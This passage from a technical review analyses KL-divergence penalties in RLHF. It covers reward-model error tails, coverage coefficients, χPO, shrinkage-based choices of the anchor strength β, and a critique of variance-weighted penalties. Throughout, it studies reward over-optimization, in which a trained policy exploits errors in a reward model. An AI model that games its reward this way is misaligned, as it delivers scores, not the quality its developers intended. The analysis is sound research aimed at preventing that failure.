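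Independence is a strong assumption, though. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't push average quality past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the normal tail formula gives 1.) They suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. On a prompt with errors like these, a larger β would limit the damage, but separating the reliable responses from the unreliable ones would take an adjustment for each response.

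One test of whether reward errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding about 13 nats of divergence. The search therefore didn't find a catastrophic policy, though one may exist. Both models are small, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

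If reward errors did have heavy tails, an evidence-weighted penalty wouldn't help, because the objective would have no maximum at any finite β. Bounding the reward would help, but it causes problems where true outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading agent's rewards are clipped, huge losses are penalized no more than losses at the clipping limit.

### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

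Even when the tails are light, reward model training doesn't directly control σ(x). Training keeps the mean squared error low on responses like those in the data, but a large error on a very rare response hardly affects that mean. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this makes KL divergence too weak a safeguard, and they use a measure of coverage that better fits the mean squared error.

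Assume that the comparisons come from the reference policy. The coverage coefficient of a policy is its average probability ratio to the reference:

C(π) = E_(y∼π) [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

C equals 1 for the reference policy and grows when the policy favors responses that are rare in the data. With several prompts, it is averaged over them. All-policy coverage, also called all-policy concentrability, requires C to be reasonably small for every policy that training could produce. Single-policy coverage requires this only for one good policy, which the trained policy should match. If labelers have compared thousands of clear and muddled explanations of a tax rule, but none in verse, the data cover a policy that explains the rule clearly but don't cover every policy, since one of them answers in verse.

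An algorithm that needs only single-policy coverage will do nearly as well as the best policy the data cover, even if the data don't cover other policies. Such algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning that they lower the estimated reward where data are scarce. This keeps them from favoring an answer in verse just because its estimated reward is high by chance. An algorithm that uses the reward model's estimates without adjusting them generally needs all-policy coverage.

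Huang and colleagues show how a KL penalty can fail as a form of pessimism, even though it discourages rare responses. Their example has one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to a safe response, 1/(2n) to each of two rare responses, and the rest to the fourth. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for one of the rare responses, and 0 for the other two. The learner doesn't know which rare response is the good one, and there is a substantial chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the reward model may score the wrong one higher.

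With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the wrong rare response 96% of the time. Its true average reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. Raising β helps, but no value makes the policy give the safe response more than about 94% of the time, because a strong anchor also keeps it giving the worthless fourth response. Under the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose, again at β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the safe response more than 99% of the time.

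The scale σ(x) explains the failure. The standard deviation of the errors under the reference policy is only 0.03 here, but their sub-Gaussian scale is about 0.26. With a million comparisons, the standard deviation falls to 0.001, while the scale falls only to about 0.19. More data make the reward model's mistakes rarer, but this tightens the KL bound very little.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

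The proposed penalty adds the chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues define as half of C(π) − 1. Its advantage follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The false gain is the average under the reference policy of (π/π_ref − 1) · e, so

false gain on x ≤ s(x) · √(C_x(π) − 1)

where C_x is the coefficient on that prompt and s(x) is the ordinary standard deviation of the errors, which training does reduce. The inequality also covers many heavy-tailed errors, since it needs only a finite variance. In the power-law example, the policy that had moved just 0.003 nats has a coverage coefficient of about ten billion.

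The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO treats β·log z as the implied reward of a response. χPO uses

β · (z + log z)

and clips the difference between the two responses in each pair. For small z the logarithm dominates and the method behaves like DPO. For large z the linear term dominates, and raising a rare response's probability becomes much more expensive. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the conversion from rewards to policies breaks down.

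With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply the reference policy's probability for a response by up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The added term lowers this limit to 1 + 1/β = 21, up to a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

R · e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

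where R is the range of the reward (at least 1), |Π| is the number of candidate policies and 1 − δ is the probability that the guarantee holds. Only the coverage of π* appears, so this is a single-policy guarantee. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the candidate policies include the optimal one and that the implied rewards have a limited range. The factor e^(2R) is 7 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5, so the theorem is better evidence about how the error scales than about its size. The authors also prove that no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee for general preferences, which may be circular.

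The best β depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n avoids the need to know it, but the bound then contains C(π*) instead of its square root. The theory therefore ties the anchor strength to the size of the whole dataset, n, with the same β for every prompt. This result supports using a different divergence, but it doesn't support varying β by prompt.

### New prompts and new responses

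So far, only the responses have changed between the reward model's training and its use. The prompts may change too. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare the distribution of labeled prompts, ρ_label, with the distribution ρ on which the policy is used. They show that the error in the policy's average reward is at most the reward model's root mean squared training error multiplied by two factors:

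C_prompt = √( E_(x∼ρ_label) [(ρ(x)/ρ_label(x))²] )

C_pol = the largest value over labeled prompts x of √( E_(y∼π_ref) [(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))²] )

C_pol is the square root of the coverage coefficient on the worst prompt, and a penalty can lower it to 1 by keeping the policy at the reference. C_prompt does not depend on the policy, so changing β has no effect on it, and only labeling different prompts can lower it. For example, if 96% of the labeled prompts are in English but half of the prompts in use are in other languages, C_prompt is about 2.6, assuming the mix of prompts is otherwise the same. If some prompts in use have no counterpart among the labeled ones, C_prompt is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

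However, this bound covers how accurately the reward model estimates the policy's reward, not whether the policy has exploited the errors. If a policy stays at the reference on Hungarian prompts, its estimated reward there may be badly wrong, but its false gain is zero. A larger β on unfamiliar prompts can therefore limit the harm from prompt shift without reducing the shift.

The bound by Tang and colleagues can't show how much that would help. It combines the average training error over all labeled prompts with the policy's movement on the worst prompt, so moving far on a prompt with thousands of comparisons raises C_pol just as much as on a prompt with three.

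### Local coverage

Asking the data to cover every possible policy is excessive if training keeps the policy near the reference. Song and colleagues therefore introduced a local condition. In the version given by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, every policy within κ nats of the reference must have a probability ratio of at most C_κ for every response. If the trained policy stays in that neighborhood, it falls short of the best policy there by at most

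C_κ · √err

where err is the mean squared error in the policy's implied reward differences, measured on pairs of responses from the reference.

It therefore matters where the penalty is measured. A penalty estimated from the policy's own samples rises when the policy starts producing something new. DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset, so the probability of a response outside it can grow without raising the loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), states as a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

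However, Chen and colleagues point out that a KL limit doesn't guarantee local coverage. As calculated in the background section, a divergence of 0.1 nats is compatible with a probability ratio of about 22,000. Long responses can have far smaller probabilities under the reference policy, and then C_κ is so large that the bound is useless. Local coverage is more plausible if the model can represent only a limited set of policies near the reference. The condition also doesn't involve a varying β, since one κ and one C_κ apply to all prompts.

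### How much data a KL-regularized policy needs

Recent papers on bandit problems, in which the learner makes one choice per context, show how fast the error falls with more data. RLHF is a bandit problem if a whole response counts as one choice. In these papers, a policy's score is its true reward minus β times its divergence, so the penalty is part of the goal.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, showed that single-policy coverage is enough for the error to fall like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. Their algorithm lowers each response's reward according to how poorly the data cover it, then applies the ordinary optimal policy formula with a fixed β. They also proved that the data required must grow in proportion to a coverage coefficient. For a class of divergences that includes chi-squared,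 their method reached the same rate without this pessimism or any coverage condition. This favors changing the divergence, though the objective itself then heavily penalizes rare responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/n rate for forward KL, which averages the log-ratio over the reference policy's responses.

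For the simplest case, with S contexts and A possible responses to each, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Let C be the largest probability ratio between the optimal policy and the reference. The error is about

S·A·C / (β·n) when β is above √(S·A·C/n), and √(S·A·C/n) when it is below

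With 100 prompts, 10 responses to each, C = 5 and a million observed rewards, the threshold is β = 0.07. The error is about 0.01 at β = 0.5 and about 0.07 at any β below the threshold. A strong anchor makes the target easier to learn, but it also keeps the target closer to the reference, so the target is a smaller improvement.

If β is large enough, the KL penalty can replace pessimism without lowering any rewards. Ji and colleagues compare several results, including a bound for a learner that uses its reward estimates unadjusted. For rewards between 0 and 1, this bound has an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. An upper bound may overstate the loss, but Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that the unadjusted estimator can lose a constant fraction of the achievable value when one situation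 offers many rarely seen actions and β is less than roughly the range of possible values divided by log n. The pessimistic estimator avoids this loss. The threshold has the same form as in the four-response example, where the KL penalty failed at β below 1/(2·log n).

Pessimism isn't always necessary. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) achieves fast rates in two-player games with ordinary least-squares estimates, though under a coverage condition suited to games.

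These results all assume a fixed dataset, but some developers can collect more comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from a fixed dataset with a version of DPO that gathers new comparisons on its own responses in each round. To reach an error of ε, the first method needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons, while the second needs only about C·log(1/ε). Each round moves the policy closer to the target, so its samples cover the target better in the next round. The proof applies to a simple class of policies and requires large enough batches. Where new labels are cheap, collecting them may be better than holding the policy back.

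### Adjusting responses or adjusting prompts

Pessimism and a larger β(x) can both restrain the policy where data are thin, but their effects differ. Suppose every response to a prompt has appeared in the data exactly three times. A pessimistic algorithm that works from these counts subtracts the same amount from each response's estimated reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whereas a larger β(x) would hold the policy closer to the reference. If some responses are well tested and others are untested, a larger β(x) restrains the policy from moving toward either group, while pessimism shifts it toward the well-tested ones.

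Changing the divergence also acts only within each prompt. If the errors on the two prompts from the start of this section have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and the policy has C_x = 5 on both, the chi-squared bound allows false gains of 0.2 and 2, the same tenfold gap as before. χPO with a single β can stop the policy from putting too much probability on rare responses, but it can't account for one prompt's scores being ten times less reliable than the other's.

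The theoretical case for varying β by prompt therefore rests on the two false-gain bounds, σ(x)·√(2·KL(x)) and its chi-squared counterpart. They show that the same divergence carries more risk on some prompts than on others, but not that varying β is the best response. The bandit results give some reason for caution. In the setting of Ji and colleagues, pessimism with a fixed β already matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so for their objective, varying β could bring a large improvement only on problems easier than the worst case.

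## Deriving an anchor strength from the amount of evidence

An estimate based on little data is often extreme by chance. Statisticians therefore pull such estimates toward an average, and pull harder when there is less data. This technique, called shrinkage, gives a formula for β(x), because shrinking a reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising β.

Take a single prompt. Suppose the true rewards of its possible responses follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The reward model's estimate r̂(y) differs from the true reward by independent normal noise with variance σ₀²/n, where n is the number of comparisons behind each estimate. Given the estimate, the expected true reward is the posterior mean:

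m + w · (r̂(y) − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ₀²/n)

With few comparisons, w is close to 0 and the estimate hardly counts. With many, it is close to 1. Now use the posterior mean as the reward in the optimal policy formula. The term m·(1 − w) is the same for every response, so it disappears into Z(x), which leaves

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(w · r̂(y)/β)

Multiplying the reward by w does the same as dividing β by w. A policy that trains on the raw estimates should therefore use

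β(x) = β · (1 + σ₀²/(n·τ²))

Here are the results for two responses that start at 50/50, with an estimated gap of 1, β = 0.5, τ² = 1 and σ₀² = 4:

| Comparisons per response (n) | β(x) | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| No shrinkage | 0.5 | 0.88 |

Most of the adjustment has happened by n = 16. Under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the useful divergence keeps growing with the logarithm of the data because their extra comparisons add new responses. Here, extra comparisons only make the estimates for the same responses more precise.

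Shrinkage matters more the harder a policy is optimized for high scores. If 100 responses each have one comparison behind them, the highest estimate is on average 5.6 above the mean, but the true reward of that response is only about 1.1 above it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, describe the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to fall short of its estimate. They recommend Bayesian adjustment as a form of "disciplined skepticism". The posterior mean in this example is 1.1, so a developer who uses it should not expect the true reward to fall short.

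### What one comparison is worth

The value σ₀² = 4 comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If labelers prefer one response with probability p, a single comparison carries information p(1 − p) about the reward gap. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses this quantity to decide which pairs to label. After n comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly 1/(n·p(1 − p)). As *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out, a label is most informative near an even split, where p(1 − p) = 1/4, so the variance is at least about 4/n. For a gap of 3, where p is about 0.95, the variance is about 22/n, because lopsided comparisons show which response is better but not by how much.

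This makes 4/n the noise in one response's reward if labelers compare it n times with other responses whose rewards are already known. If they compare two responses only with each other, 4/n is the noise in the gap between the two rewards. This corresponds to σ₀² = 2 and raises the probability at n = 1 from 0.60 to 0.66.

The normal approximation is also poor for small n. After a single comparison, the gap that best fits the data is infinite, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that reward datasets typically compare a given response with another only once. InstructGPT's rankings gave each response three to eight comparisons, but all from one labeler. Reward models work despite this because they generalize from similar prompts and responses, so n in the formula has to be an effective count that includes related comparisons.

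The other unknown is τ², the true spread of rewards. At n = 1, setting τ² to 0.25 instead of 1 lowers the probability of the better response to 0.53, and setting τ² to 4 raises that probability to 0.73. At n = 100, the same two values give 0.85 and 0.88. So the guess about τ² matters most on prompts with little data, where the formula is meant to help most.

### Subtracting uncertainty does something else

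A common alternative is to optimize r̂(x, y) − k·u(x, y), where u is the standard error of the estimate and k sets the degree of caution. If every response to a prompt has the same standard error u(x), the subtraction leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the common factor exp(−k·u(x)/β) also appears in Z(x) and cancels. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves the same result for multi-step tasks when the shift in reward depends only on the starting state.

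Suppose two responses score 3 and 2, each with a standard error of 2. Subtracting one standard error gives 1 and 0, and subtracting ten gives −17 and −18. The gap stays at 1, so at β = 0.5 the policy gives the better-scoring response a probability of 0.88 however many standard errors the developer subtracts. Shrinkage would narrow the gap and lower that probability to 0.60.

The formula for β(x) is exact only when all the responses to a prompt have equal evidence behind them. Suppose response A has an estimate of 1 from one comparison, and response B has an estimate of 0 from 400. Subtracting one standard error lowers A to −1 and B to −0.1, which reduces the probability of A to 0.14. The posterior means depend on m, the average reward for the prompt. If m = 0, A's posterior mean is still slightly higher than B's, and A gets a probability of 0.60. If m = −1, A's high estimate is probably luck,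 and A gets only 0.24. No value of β(x) can make B more likely than A, because a larger β only pulls the policy back toward 50/50.

### Weighting the divergence by reward variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested a closely related penalty on language models. They first trained ten reward heads, small output layers on a shared frozen model, on about 50,000 comparisons. The heads disagreed widely: the variance of their scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. The method multiplies the log-ratio in the KL penalty by this variance, so PPO maximizes the average of

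r̂(x, y) − β · σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

If the variance depends only on the prompt, this is an evidence-weighted penalty with β(x) = β·σ²(x). It resembles the shrinkage formula when σ² is much larger than τ², since 1 + σ²/τ² is then roughly σ²/τ². The two differ more when data is plentiful. In the earlier example, variance weighting gives 0.62 and shrinkage gives 0.60 at n = 1, but at n = 16 they give 0.9997 and 0.83. As the variance goes to zero, the anchor disappears, along with its other benefits, such as keeping the output varied and coherent.

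Variance weighting also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so the penalty becomes ten times larger relative to the reward. Shrinkage avoids this because τ² and σ² grow by the same factor.

Banerjee and colleagues support the method with three theorems. One concerns the estimated gain minus β times its standard deviation, and shows that the maximum of this quantity over policies probably doesn't exceed the best achievable true gain. The paper states that this holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−N/β²), where N is the number of possible prompt-response pairs. This would mean that a larger, more cautious β gives less confidence. The proof instead leads to 1 − exp(−β²/N), so a useful guarantee needs β to be at least about √N, which is astronomically large for a language model.

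Another theorem concerns risk, defined as the probability that a trained policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The theorem replaces the KL divergence with a squared distance between probabilities, so the ordinary penalty moves the policy in the direction of r̂ and the weighted penalty moves it in the direction of r̂/σ². Under the theorem, the weighted direction is never riskier than the ordinary one.

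The step size cancels out of the proof, so in this theory a stronger uniform penalty doesn't reduce the risk at all. It makes losses smaller but not rarer. Weighting can make them rarer, because the policy gets more of its total gain from prompts and responses with reliable scores. If all the variances are equal, the two directions coincide and so do the risks. (The proof lets probabilities sum to something other than 1, but adding that condition leaves the inequality intact.)

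The last theorem gives a closed form for the best policy under the KL version:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/(β·σ²(x, y)))

Its proof divides the objective by σ²(x, y) inside the average over responses. That is legitimate when the variance is the same for every response to the prompt, and the formula is then exact. Otherwise it is wrong. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

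π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r̂(x, y) − λ)/(β·σ²(x, y)) − 1)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take two responses that start at 50/50 with equal rewards, variances of 1 and 4, and β = 1. The true optimum is about 0.74 for the more certain response and 0.26 for the other. The published formula gives 50/50 if both rewards are 0, 0.68/0.32 if both are 1, and 0.32/0.68 if both are −1, although comparisons can't tell these cases apart.

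The policy leaves the reference here even though the rewards are equal, because the weighted term isn't a divergence. Moving probability away from the uncertain response lowers the term four times as fast as adding it to the certain response raises it. At the optimum the penalty is −0.39, which makes it a bonus for leaving the reference. This effect is closer to the pessimism described earlier than to a stronger anchor. It may be sensible caution, since it favors the better-tested response, but it can also push a policy away from a reference that was fine.

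### Does the gain come from the weighting?

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the method with three options, the worst of which also has the noisiest estimate. They drew 1,000 sets of estimates and optimized a policy for each, starting from equal probabilities. The policy did worse than the starting point 39% of the time without variance information and 0.15% of the time with it. (The second figure presumably comes from a fitted curve, since 0.15% of 1,000 is one and a half cases.) The example favors caution. If the noisiest option had been the best, avoiding it would have given up much of the possible gain.

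For language models, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the weighted penalty for each of seven combinations of policy and reward. Average true reward did not differ significantly in any of them. The risk fell in all seven:

| Policy | Source of the reward | Risk with ordinary PPO | Risk with weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward heads | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.41 |
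| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The paper reports all seven reductions as statistically significant, but only four clearly are. For the three small ones, the usual two-proportion test with 80 policies per group gives p-values of about 0.19 and 0.24, not the reported 0.03 to 0.04.

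A weighted penalty can also be stronger overall, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of added strength. The GPT-2 experiment does this best. Banerjee and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the weighted version so that both ended at a similar divergence. The reward heads' average variance was a little over 4 on benchmark responses, and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the average strengths were probably close too. A uniformly stronger penalty should reduce both the average gain and the spread between policies. The variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, but the mean rose from 0.31 to 0.34, so the drop in variance looks like an effect of the weighting.

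*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), an earlier version of the work, makes the result less convincing. It also used GPT-2 and the same two coefficients, but multiplied the log-ratio by the standard deviation instead of the variance. Both groups ended between 1.2 and 1.4 nats from the reference. A second run repeated the experiment with more policies.

| Experiment | Policies per group | Mean reward, ordinary | Mean reward, weighted | Variance, ordinary | Variance, weighted |
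|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 2024, repeated | 100 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| 2025 | 80 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.012 |

In the first experiment the reference policy scored 0.19, so weighting removed most of the gain. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the weighted policies would fall below the reference, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones, so weighting would have increased the risk. In the repeat, the same calculation gives 2% for the weighted policies and 8% for the ordinary ones. Weighting made the policies more alike every time, but its effect on the mean, and therefore on the risk, varied widely between experiments.

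It's also unclear how much the spread between policies reflects errors in the reward. In the 2025 version, every GPT-2 policy trained on the average of the ten heads, so the policies shared any errors in that average and differed only through the randomness of training. The 2024 version trained each policy on the scores of a single head, which is closer to the theorem's setting.

The variance across heads is also an imperfect weight. Comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so the heads can disagree about that constant, which raises σ² without affecting the optimal policy. Banerjee and colleagues checked that the heads also disagree about the difference between two responses' scores, but the algorithm uses the variance of the raw scores.

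The Mistral and Qwen experiments provide weaker evidence about reward errors. A large language model estimated a range for how people would rate each text's aesthetic value out of 100, such as 30 to 60. The training reward was a random draw from that range, and the "true" reward was the midpoint. A real reward model repeats the same error whenever it scores the same text, but this noise was redrawn each time, so it averaged out during training and left no lasting error for the policy to exploit.

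For these two models, the paper lists one set of training settings for both methods and doesn't report the final divergences. A uniform distribution over a 30-point range has a variance of 75, so the weighted penalty could have been far stronger than the other method's, unless the adaptive KL controller, which had the same target for both, compensated. The listed learning rate for Qwen is also about 4,500 times smaller than GPT-2's, so unless it is a misprint, the Qwen policies can hardly have changed during training.

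Another experiment varied the rating scale for Qwen. The variance between ordinary policies was 4.5 times that between weighted ones with ratings from 1 to 100, but only 1.8 times with ratings from 1 to 10. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the decline to σ varying less from text to text, as their theory predicts. But a narrower scale also makes σ² smaller everywhere, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward, and the experiment can't separate this explanation from theirs.

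Giving both methods the same average coefficient would not necessarily give them the same total penalty. *MGE-PO* (2026), which varies the KL penalty by token, warns that weights may be correlated with the divergences they multiply. For example, if two prompts have divergences of 0.1 and 1 nats, weights of 0.5 and 1.5 produce a total penalty 41% higher than two weights of 1, and swapping the weights makes it 41% lower. A better control would shuffle the values of σ² among prompts, then adjust β until the final divergence matches. If the shuffled weights worked equally well, the benefit would not come from matching each prompt's weight to its evidence. Neither paper includes this control.

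### The reference policy as a prior

Shrinkage applies Bayesian reasoning to rewards, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies it to the policy itself. In Bayes' rule, a posterior is proportional to a prior times the likelihood of the evidence. The optimal policy has the same form, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to this posterior, as derived in the background section, so it is a form of variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for agents that act over many steps.

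On this view the penalty is part of the goal. Without it, even a perfect reward would lead the model to give the single best response every time, and Korbak and colleagues think a language model should keep a range of responses. A critic could object that developers who want variety should reward it directly, and that staying close to the original model is a shortcut. Defenders can reply that no reward model captures everything people care about, and that a good Bayesian doesn't trust one blindly.

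This reading seems to call for an evidence-dependent β. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent pieces of evidence, so n of them would turn exp(r/β) into exp(n·r/β), making the anchor strength proportional to 1/n. Variance weighting has this form, since σ² is σ₀²/n. But r does not measure the amount of evidence, so a score of 1 has the same effect on the posterior whether it rests on one comparison or a thousand. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) accordingly calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, which include β.

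*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) justifies the penalty more practically, on the grounds that a preference model may be more accurate near the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues gave a similar reason. If so, the penalty should depend on how quickly accuracy falls as the policy moves away from the reference, and this rate can differ between prompts.

### Fixing the reward instead

The shrinkage formula works by correcting the reward, so why not correct the reward and leave the anchor alone? For a developer who cares about expected reward, that is the right answer. The objective is linear in the reward and the divergence doesn't involve it, so averaging over everything the true reward might be gives

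E_(y∼π) [posterior mean of r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The β here is the value the developer would choose if the rewards were known exactly, and it is the same for every prompt. A reward model that already outputs posterior means needs no further weighting. Using β(x) as well would shrink the gap twice, and in the example with n = 1 the probability of the better response would fall from 0.60 to 0.52.

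Shrinking the reward also has an advantage over raising β(x) during training. Both give the same optimum on each prompt, but raising β(x) makes the prompt's objective 1/w times as large, or five times as large at n = 1. This wouldn't matter if the policy reached the optimum on every prompt. But a real policy shares parameters across prompts and stops short of the optimum, so raising β(x) would give the prompts with the least evidence too much influence.

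To check whether a reward model already shrinks its scores enough, developers can group held-out comparisons by the amount of related training data and look at pairs with a predicted gap of 1. Labelers should prefer the higher-scoring response in 73% of these pairs. If they do in every group, no weighting is needed. If the figure is 60% in the group with the least data, a gap of about 0.4 would fit better, and β should be about 2.5 times as high there. This slightly overcorrects, because averaging over uncertain gaps also pulls the percentage toward 50. The check covers only responses like those in the dataset, though, while fine-tuning will favor responses whose scores are too high.

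A reward model can also learn to express its uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains one to output a distribution over preferences, which it can update from examples in its prompt. Its confidence depends on a KL coefficient in its own training, and lower values go with stronger predictions. Someone still has to choose how cautious to be, but they do so when training the reward model instead of the policy.

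That decision is hard because the result depends on the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address the same problem in online experiments at Meta, where teams pick the treatments that look best and then overestimate their effects. They warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after such selection. In the 2026 version of the paper, their model gives each experiment its own prior variance, drawn from a distribution that can allow for occasional large effects. The counterpart in RLHF would be a separate τ² for each prompt.

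An evidence-dependent β is still useful where correcting the reward is impossible or ineffective. DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but its loss contains β, which can vary between comparisons. GRPO, in its original form, divides the rewards on each prompt by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by w has no effect, but a larger β(x) still keeps the policy closer to the reference. A developer who doubts the prior also has reason to doubt the posterior means, and may prefer to limit the worst case. Capping the false-gain bound σ(x)·√(2·KL(x)) at the same value for every prompt allows less divergence where σ(x) is larger.

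Developers who weigh losses more heavily than equal gains may also want to keep the policy closer to the reference when evidence is scarce, even with perfect posterior means. In the example with n = 1, the correctly shrunk policy has an expected gain of 0.02 over the reference, with a standard deviation of 0.12. At n = 16, the expected gain is 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.21. These developers would therefore hold the policy back further on the first prompt. Over thousands of prompts with independent errors, the losses and gains would nearly average out, so this extra caution would only reduce the total gain. Caution makes more sense when a bad answer to one prompt is harmful in itself, or when a reward model has the same error on many prompts.

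## Measuring how much evidence stands behind a reward score

The formulas in the previous section need a number for each prompt, such as the variance of the reward estimates or the effective count of comparisons behind them. Developers can't just count the comparisons for each prompt, because almost no prompt given to the policy matches a labeled prompt word for word. So researchers have tried to estimate the uncertainty from the reward model or check whether its training data contain similar text.

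### Too little data, or raters who disagree

A reward model may predict that half of raters will prefer response A to response B for two very different reasons. Perhaps 1,000 people compared the two and split evenly. Or perhaps the model has no relevant data, and the true share is as likely to be 10% as 90%. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, distinguish these cases by splitting the variance of a rater's choice into two parts:

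total variance = variance of the predicted share across plausible models + average variance of the choice under each model

Epistemic uncertainty, the part before the plus sign, shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty, the part after it, comes from disagreement or inconsistency among raters, and more data won't remove it. The total is 0.25 on both prompts. On the prompt with the even split, nearly all of it is aleatoric. On the prompt without data, 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric.

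An evidence-weighted penalty should depend only on epistemic uncertainty. If raters really are evenly split between two responses, both should get the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy toward either one and no extra restraint is needed.

This is a problem for reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. These models add little computation, since they need only one more output. But *RewardUQ* classes the variance in such models, which include the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM), as aleatoric. These models assume that each reward is a random draw from a normal distribution, and comparisons can barely distinguish noisy rewards from a smaller gap between them. If two rewards have means 2 apart and variances of 1, about 82% of raters should prefer the better response. A noiseless gap of 1.5 predicts the same share. The training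 also does nothing to raise the variance on prompts unlike the data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes two related methods. One extends the Bradley-Terry likelihood to whole reward distributions and penalizes the policy for uncertainty. The other learns the quantiles of the reward and trains the policy on the lower ones.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also predict quantiles, and add a calibration step. They train their model on responses with numerical rewards, and use the predicted median as the score and half the width of a prediction interval as the uncertainty. To set the width, they hold out some rated responses and count how many adjacent quantile bands it takes to capture each true rating. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90%, they use the 900th smallest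 count for every new response. The intervals then cover at least 90% of true ratings on average if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which stops being true once training changes how the policy writes.

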